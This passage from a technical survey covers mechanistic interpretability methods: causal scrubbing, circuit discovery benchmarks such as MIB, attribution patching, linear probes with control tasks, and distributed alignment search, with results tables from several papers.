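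Causal scrubbing accepts an explanation in which every part of the model matters and keeps all the information it receives, because such an explanation treats no two inputs as equivalent and so permits no swaps between them. Interchange interventions can reject the same explanation. Causal scrubbing also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out, whereas interchange accuracy scores each pair of inputs separately.

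Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. It copies the parts of the model so that every path from input to output can receive its own prompt, which produces mixtures that ordinary patching can't. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Both tests check only the final output, so an explanation can pass both even if it includes an invented step that never affects the answer. The full form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, is stricter because it requires the algorithm and the model to agree on every intermediate variable after every intervention. To check this, researchers need an explicit translation from activations to the values of each variable, which they rarely have. Jenner is not sure that the strictest test is always best, since it also makes an acceptable explanation harder to find.

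### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is a good criterion. The tests cover four tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits in pretrained language models by hand, and ten small transformers built to contain a known circuit.

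They gave each circuit two scores on separate sets of 100 prompts. The faithfulness score F measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. The behavioural score Q is, on most tasks, the proportion of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including its mistakes. Geng and colleagues then compared circuits of equal size. A pair is misranked if circuit B behaves better than circuit W but W gets the higher faithfulness score:

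Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B).

The table gives the results for circuits that four automated discovery methods found in the pretrained models. Each loss is the average difference in Q, in percentage points, within the misranked pairs.

| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
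| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

Under resampling, the faithfulness score (F) ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs. In most of these cases, that circuit was only slightly worse. Some reversals between nearly equal circuits are also expected, because F depends on all the output probabilities and Q only on the answer. Replacing F with a score based on logit differences gave a similar overall error rate.

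The type of replacement can matter much more. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a year that must be later than a given one. Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by swapping parts of the published circuit for other parts of the model. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, where the average loss was 25.5 points. But zero ablation did better than mean replacement when they compared the published IOI circuit with its altered versions, misranking only 3.9% of the pairs compared with 33.9%.

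These figures need caution because Q also depends on an intervention. A circuit can't run without the rest of the model, so when Geng and colleagues measured Q, they always replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. Some of the jump from 4.4% to 53.4% may therefore reflect disagreement between zero ablation and resampling, rather than show that zero ablation picks the worse explanation. In favour of Q, the known circuits in the ten purpose-built models scored between 97% and 100%, and circuits generally scored lower the more Geng and colleagues altered them. But the published circuit for one of the pretrained models, which completes Python documentation, scored only 34%.

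Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the parts that remain. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better-behaved circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per case, and a restored signal can contain information that the circuit could never compute. Still, the result suggests that a small number of replaced inputs can determine which circuit scores higher. When choosing between two circuits, it helps to compare them under more than one replacement and to treat the ranking with suspicion if the order changes.

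### Patching a direction that the model may not use

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If v is a vector of length one, the patch changes the activation a to

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v,

where a′ is the activation on the other prompt. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can produce exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the model normally leaves idle.

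They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the idle one, although the direction appears to be where the network stores its input.

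Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They trained one direction in an MLP block, and another in the residual stream, to represent the order of the names. They removed the part of each direction that the relevant later matrices map to zero, and also patched the whole activation.

| What they patched | MLP block: logit difference removed | Residual stream: logit difference removed |
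|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't influence the output by itself is removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation doesn't weaken the model's preference for the right answer.

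In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions. They think the patches reveal facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a genuine representation may well have a disconnected part.

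Wu and colleagues also argue that good directions fail the check. In the toy network, the third unit is clearly the right one to patch. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Rescaled to length one, it gives 5, so the good direction passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. The bad direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output, so the example can't show whether the check works.

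Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of trials, although GPT-2 does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They read this as a failure to find any structure, and they report interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely flips an answer alone.

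The main disagreement is over whether the MLP block represents the order of the names. It might contain two copies of the signal that normally cancel out, which would explain why patching the whole block has little effect. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because directions that are effective when patched seem to exist in every MLP block between two communicating components. They found one even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that an effective patch doesn't show where the model performs the computation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but someone who wants to locate a computation should also patch the whole component and avoid relying on a direction whose effect then disappears.

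### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A single direction is a restrictive way to look for a variable. Some concepts may have a more complicated representation, so it seems reasonable to allow a more flexible map from activations to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

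- the possible inputs form a countable set, as text does;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the value of any variable from that activation. After the swap, the map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The network can therefore give that answer even if only the map contains the algorithm.

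The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used small Pythia language models and a two-step algorithm for the IOI task. With a neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. It was also high for trained models too small to do the task, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

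One partial remedy is to allow only linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy followed the model's real ability much more closely during training. But linear maps can miss concepts with a non-linear representation, and they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Another partial remedy is to test on new material, since the flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. A third is to run the same search on a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, to show how much of a score comes from the map.

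### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation can pass even a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

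One network contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logic gates that matched its activations. Two candidate algorithms also matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, and together they could be mapped onto it in 159 different ways. Larger networks had far more valid explanations, while training on several tasks at once reduced the number. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

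A tiny network may be a poor guide to language models, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large one. Yavuz ran a more limited test on three pretrained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their values from the first-step question, and in 28 of 32 cases the model then favoured the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the switch. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

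Anyone who had found only one of those subsets might have presented it as the mechanism. But the subsets needn't be rival explanations, because the model may spread the information over many neurons, so that changing any few of them is enough.

Researchers have not settled whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be true, because changing the analytic method may alter more than changing the prompts does.

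Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. A developer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit that lets them do so reliably. An auditor who tells a regulator how a model reaches its decisions has a harder job, because a different circuit with the same score might support a different explanation. The auditor should report how many alternatives they tried and which conclusions held for all of them.

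## Finding the components that produce a behaviour

Many parts of a model could be making it refuse harmless requests. Even GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. If each head is counted as having three inputs, the model also has 32,491 edges, which are direct connections from one component's output to another's input. Patching an edge changes only what the second component receives from the first. Exact patching takes a separate run for every edge, so most methods replace it with a gradient estimate, a learned mask, or a similarity score computed without intervening on the model.

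### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the output score M by δ, the change in an activation a between the two prompts. That product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion,

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …,

where H holds the second derivatives of M. The estimate leaves out the curvature term and everything after it.

The version for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so patching the edge from a sender u to a receiver v changes v's input by δᵤ, the change in u's output. The estimated effect is the dot product of δᵤ and the gradient of M with respect to v's input. One backward pass gives that gradient for every receiver, after which each edge requires only its dot product.

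The estimate can miss an effect completely where the score has saturated. Suppose the score is M(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a up to 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 × (−3) = 0. The reverse patch, from 0 to 3, raises the score by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3. Attention heads can saturate like this because the softmax hardly changes once a head gives nearly all its weight to one position.

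### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two activations. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt = M(a + δ) − M(a).

In the example, as the value goes from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect. In practice, the software averages over a limited number of points. Five points at the centres of equal intervals give −1.2 here, and ten give −0.9.

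Mueller and colleagues test two variants in their benchmark, MIB, with five steps each. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations from one value to the other, one layer at a time. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the input token vectors, and the network computes everything else from the blend. EAP-IG-inputs takes less computation, but it moves every activation at once, so the formula is no longer guaranteed to give the exact effect of any single component.

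*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) compares different numbers of points, with heads and MLP blocks as the candidates. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and task, CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve) was 0.46 with a single gradient, 0.82 with five points, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. A random ranking usually scores between 0.25 and 0.3. For edges, going from five points to ten made little difference (1.56 and 1.61).

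Changing the rules of the backward pass can work as well as adding points. AttnLRP and GIM both change the rules for a transformer's nonlinear parts, and they scored 1.32 and 1.31 on heads and MLP blocks with a single gradient per prompt pair. RelP also changes the rules but scored only 0.72.

### Pruning edges and learning masks

Automated circuit discovery largely began with ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC starts from the full graph and prunes it greedily. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), it removes an edge if doing so leaves the task score within a set tolerance of the full model's score, and otherwise keeps it.

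Each of ACDC's decisions about what to remove depends on the earlier ones. If either of two heads can supply the answer, ACDC can safely remove the one it tests first, but then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit works, but it doesn't show that the model has a spare head, and testing the two in the reverse order would have produced a different circuit.

Mask learning adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask value m between 0 and 1 and passes on m·a + (1 − m)·a′, a blend of its original and counterfactual activations. Gradient descent then minimises

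D(full model, masked model) + λ Σ m,

where D measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are and λ is the penalty for keeping an edge. Edges with high mask values form the circuit. Training can pick up edges that matter only in combination. It still has little reason to keep two interchangeable heads, because the second adds to the penalty without bringing the outputs any closer.

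The penalty needs tuning, and each value of λ gives a circuit of a different size. Arora and colleagues propose Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which needs no penalty. Every component has a score sᵢ, and each training step draws a circuit size k at random. The mask value is σ(sᵢ + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and the constant c makes the mask values add up to k. Training on every size produces a single ranking of components, which the user can cut off at any point.

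### Scoring edges without an intervention

Information flow routes (IFR) needs neither a counterfactual prompt nor a gradient. It treats an edge as important if the sender's output resembles the receiver's total input. If x is that input and u the sender's output, the version in MIB computes

max(‖x‖ − ‖u − x‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and then divides by the total for all senders. Suppose x = (3, 1), with one sender contributing (3, 0) and another (0, 1). Their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. But if the receiver uses only the second number, the sender with the lower score is the only one that matters. IFR also has no way to tell whether an edge helps or hurts the answer, since the output score never enters the calculation.

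### What each method assumes

| Method | Contrast pair | Output score | Other edges during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Needed | Any number | As on the original prompt |
| Attribution patching | Needed, with activations close enough for a linear estimate | Differentiable | As on the original prompt |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Needed, and blends of the two inputs must produce sensible activations | Differentiable | Partly changed, along with the edge |
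| ACDC | Needed, unless another replacement value is used | Any number | As earlier removals left them |
| Mask learning | Needed, unless another replacement value is used | Differentiable | Changed together |
| IFR | Not needed | Not used | Ignored |

The output score has to track the behaviour, or the method will find the components behind something else. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt shifts the model's estimate towards it. The paper checks that its score tracks anchoring before using it to locate components. Someone studying refusals could check whether the probability of a typical opening, such as "I'm sorry", predicts whether the full answer is a refusal.

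### The MIB circuit track

MIB's circuit track has four tasks: the IOI task of naming the recipient, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model can do every task. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model, they report the probability that an edge in the circuit outranks an edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

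The other columns give CMD, the distance between the circuit's faithfulness curve and the full model's, where 0 is best. A dash means the method took more than a week or needed too much memory.

| Method | Known circuit | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
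| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Mask learning (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Path-averaged, nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

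EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across MIB. Plain EAP was often nearly as good, and it beat both path-averaged versions on ARC Challenge, where every method scored poorly. These results use counterfactual replacement. With mean replacement, EAP's score on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29, partly because MIB also uses counterfactual replacement to evaluate the circuits.

The node methods did poorly, but MIB's measure of circuit size puts them at a disadvantage. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a node circuit can't be as sparse as an edge circuit. For Llama on multiple-choice questions, path-averaged node scores had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

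The methods rank differently on the known circuit. IFR tied with EAP-IG-inputs there, although IFR's circuits in pretrained models were sometimes worse than random ones. Exact patching scored well below chance, so it usually ranked the real edges lower than the others. One network with 24 heads can't settle which method is best, but these results are a reason not to trust a method just because its circuits score well on CMD.

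### Why exact patching can lose

On the IOI task, where lower scores are better, exact edge patching scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. EAP-IG-inputs, which only approximates exact patching, did better on Qwen, scoring 0.02. One possible reason, according to Mueller and colleagues, is that exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Another is that it tests each edge alone, while a circuit's score depends on replacing many edges together.

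For two components A and B,

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B).

If either of two components can supply the answer on its own, patching one has no effect, but patching both has a large effect. That effect comes entirely from the interaction between them, so ranking components by their individual effects puts both at the bottom.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts. Patching the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads alone lowered the difference by 1.44, whereas patching them after the circuit's heads raised it by 1.08, so no single number can describe their contribution.

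The direction of the patch also affects which components are found. Researchers usually put a counterfactual activation into the original run, which is called noising. Denoising restores an original activation in the counterfactual run. One of the heads that copy the recipient's name to the output had an effect of 0.29 under noising and 2.58 under denoising, which moved it from 12th to 1st. Noising understates its importance because other heads mask it in the original run. Denoising misses different heads. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, because later heads still process the counterfactual prompt and can make little use of the signal from these nine.

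How much the two directions disagree depends on the contrast pair. When the counterfactual only swapped the names, the rankings had a correlation of 0.92. With three different names it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. A more similar pair gives more consistent scores, but it can miss components that respond to what the two prompts share. Under the name swap, the four "induction" heads, which belong to the published circuit, dropped out of the top 26 because both prompts contain a repeated name.

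EAP-IG-inputs may do well because it measures each edge while the rest of the model is also partway to the counterfactual. This is closer to MIB's circuit test than patching one edge in an otherwise intact run. Arora and colleagues' results for heads and MLP blocks fit this explanation. Exact noising averaged a CPR of about 1.15, below the 1.30 of the ten-point estimate, and exact denoising averaged 0.28, no better than chance.

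### Newer methods and the metrics they favour

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the three EAP variants with a learned mask that started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the path-averaged scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, and used integer programming to select the circuit. Brunello and colleagues intervened on whole paths from the input to the output. The table compares the teams' IOI results with Mueller and colleagues' baselines on the same private test set.

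| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Averaged scores with mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Path interventions | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Averaging several scores clearly improved CPR on both models. Better edge selection made almost no difference here, and its CMD was much worse than the baseline's when Llama answered multiple-choice questions (0.45 against 0.14). Path interventions failed on Qwen, as exact edge patching did, perhaps because both test one piece of the model at a time. Arad and colleagues found no method that was clearly best and did not compare running times.

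In September 2026, MAttr led the official MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr's score is far above 1, so its circuits exaggerate the full model's preference for the right answer several times and leave out much of what opposes it. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) also evaluated MAttr's published circuits of heads and MLP blocks on CMD. Their average works out at about 0.92, worse than the random edge rankings in MIB. The paper's own method, JuntaLearner, averaged about 0.24.

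JuntaLearner accounts for interactions between components by patching them in sets. It measures the effect of patching many different sets and raises the scores of components that appear in effective ones. The sets start large to expose joint effects, then shrink during training to distinguish the individual components. The researchers also compared it with older methods on attention heads, using five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much task performance is lost when the circuit is patched, and how much of that loss remains after subtracting the average damage to other tasks. All three measures have a maximum of 1 and give extra weight to small circuits.

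| Method | Loss when patched | Faithfulness | Loss minus damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, ranked by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Here exact patching beats the gradient estimates, and a method built to capture interactions barely improves on exact patching. The contrast with MIB probably comes from the smaller set of candidates (heads instead of edges) and the different scores. The last column also shows a problem that faithfulness doesn't measure. On Qwen3, EAP-IG found heads that mattered for the task, but patching them did more damage elsewhere on three of the five tasks, because EAP-IG repeatedly selected the same heads for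 different tasks.

### Screening by estimate and confirming by intervention

No method wins on every model and metric. The evidence favours using a gradient estimate to shorten the list of candidates and real interventions to decide which of them to keep:

1. Choose prompt pairs that differ only in what needs explaining, and check that the output score follows the behaviour.
2. Score all the edges with a path-averaged estimate. Repeat this on resampled prompts and be wary of edges whose sign changes. For heads and MLP blocks, use about ten points along the path, since five may be too few.
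3. Patch the top candidates exactly, in both directions. Include a random sample of low-ranked candidates to see what the estimate missed.
4. Patch all the kept components together, then patch everything else and leave them intact. If the joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects, the components interact, and their individual scores say little about their roles.
5. Keep the chosen components patched and screen the remaining ones again, because a backup may show its effect only now. In GPT-2 Small, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main name-copying heads were out of action.
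6. Patch the circuit on unrelated tasks. If those suffer as much, the circuit is probably general machinery that the behaviour happens to need.

A small model has only a few hundred heads, so patching each one exactly is fast enough to replace the estimate in the second step. Ranking heads by signed effect finds only those that drive the behaviour, while ranking by the size of the effect, as MIB does for CMD, also finds those that oppose it.

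## Testing how a known concept is represented and used

A circuit search may show which layers make a model refuse harmless requests, but not whether those layers represent toxicity or whether that representation causes the refusal. A user who already suspects that a particular concept is involved can test directly whether the model represents it, using a probe, and then whether that representation affects the output, using an intervention.

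### Training a linear probe

To build a probe for toxicity, the user labels a set of toxic and harmless prompts, runs the model on each, and saves the activation at a fixed layer and token position. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is toxic. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the estimates match the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The user then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts that it has not seen.

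A linear probe can succeed only if the activations for toxic and harmless prompts lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A small neural network used as a probe doesn't have this limit, so it can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but its accuracy is harder to interpret. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from activations that still identify the input, given enough training data. Such a probe may learn to distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones even if the model doesn't.

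### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's solution is to train the same kind of probe on a task that the model can't have learned. They probed ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly chose a tag for each distinct word and used it in every sentence, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

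| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network can also memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change the conclusion about where a concept is represented. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

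Control tasks have their own weakness, because they attribute all accuracy on random tags to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations normally identify the current word, which alone makes random word tags easier to learn.

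The best control depends on the shortcut that the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Patches from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. For toxicity, the likely shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, so a sensible check would be to test the probe on toxic and harmless prompts that all mention one.

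### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Both are 1 for toxic prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the model computes its refusal score as 3h₂. Editing only h₁ therefore doesn't change the score. Yet a probe that reads only h₁ classifies every prompt correctly. A straight line fitted to the refusal score against h₁ also has a slope of 3, which could be mistaken for evidence that raising h₁ by 1 raises the score by 3.

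*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses ρ for the change implied by such a fit and α for the first-order effect of the edit. Here ρ is 3 and α is 0. The paper derives three sources for the gap between them. In this case the source is an omitted variable, h₂, which always changes along with h₁ in the data but does not change when someone edits h₁ alone.

A control task wouldn't reveal this problem. The activation h₁ does contain the concept, so a probe on it could be perfectly selective. A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because the concept may be at another layer or token position, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

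### Distributed alignment search, step by step

To test whether the model uses the concept, the user has to change the concept and leave everything else alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of the activation to change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

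1. Write a causal model, a small algorithm that solves the task and contains the variable of interest.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, k.
3. Collect pairs of inputs, called the base and the source. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base with the variable's value from the source, and record the answer.
4. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the two activations into new coordinates, copy the first k coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
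5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation until they agree as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.
6. Measure the agreement on new pairs.

If R is a matrix whose k columns are the learned directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the fourth step changes the base activation a to

a + RRᵀ(a′ − a),

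where a′ is the source activation. With k = 1, this is the patch along a single direction from the earlier discussion of faithfulness.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a tiny network that outputs true only if both its inputs are 1. Its two neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs true if their sum is above 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores each input as a separate variable. The base input is (0, 1). If the first variable's value is taken from a source whose first input is 1, the hypothesized algorithm outputs true. The table shows the sum and the network's output for two such sources.

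| Swapped part | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | 1.54, false | 1.88, true |
| Whole activation | 1.88, true | 1.28, false |
| First coordinate after rotating by −20° | 1.88, true | 1.88, true |

Only the rotated coordinate gives the right answer both times. The network's weights turn the inputs by 20 degrees and the rotation turns them back, so each input has its own coordinate again. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so a search over single neurons would have wrongly rejected the hypothesis. Testing one type of pair is not enough, because each wrong candidate passes with one of the sources.

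### Checking what the variable is made of

A perfect score does not rule out a mistake about what the network represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on two pairs of objects to detect when the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair is equal and another for whether the second pair is. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best group of neurons in a brute-force search. These are training scores from the best of three runs. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its score stayed close to chance.

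They also tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The task was to determine whether the first sentence implies the second. DAS again found a perfect match, for a variable that records whether one word implies the other. But a second search inside the learned subspace found a smaller subspace that held the identity of one of the words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Apparently, BERT had stored the identities of both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

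The same check on the equality network scored only 0.51, so that network seems to represent the relation as its own variable. For toxicity, a user could search the learned subspace for the identity of the group mentioned or for particular offensive words. If the search finds either, the subspace may hold information used in a toxicity judgement that the model makes later or not at all.

### Selecting existing features with a mask

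DAS learns new directions for each variable. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) instead selects from a fixed list of features. Each feature i gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its value in the base run becomes

fᵢ + mᵢ(fᵢ′ − fᵢ),

where fᵢ′ is its value on the source. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to match the algorithm's answers, as in DAS, while favouring a mask that selects few features. The test then swaps only the selected ones.

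The list can contain the activation's neurons, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of an SAE. A mask needs the same labelled pairs and gradients as DAS, so testing SAE features this way requires supervision even though the SAE was trained without labels.

Swapping a set of neurons is the same as swapping the subspace their axes span. With enough dimensions, DAS could therefore find any solution available to a mask over neurons or principal components. If the mask still performs better, DAS may have had too few dimensions, settled on a poor solution during training, or overfitted the training pairs.

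### RAVEL and the problem of related attributes

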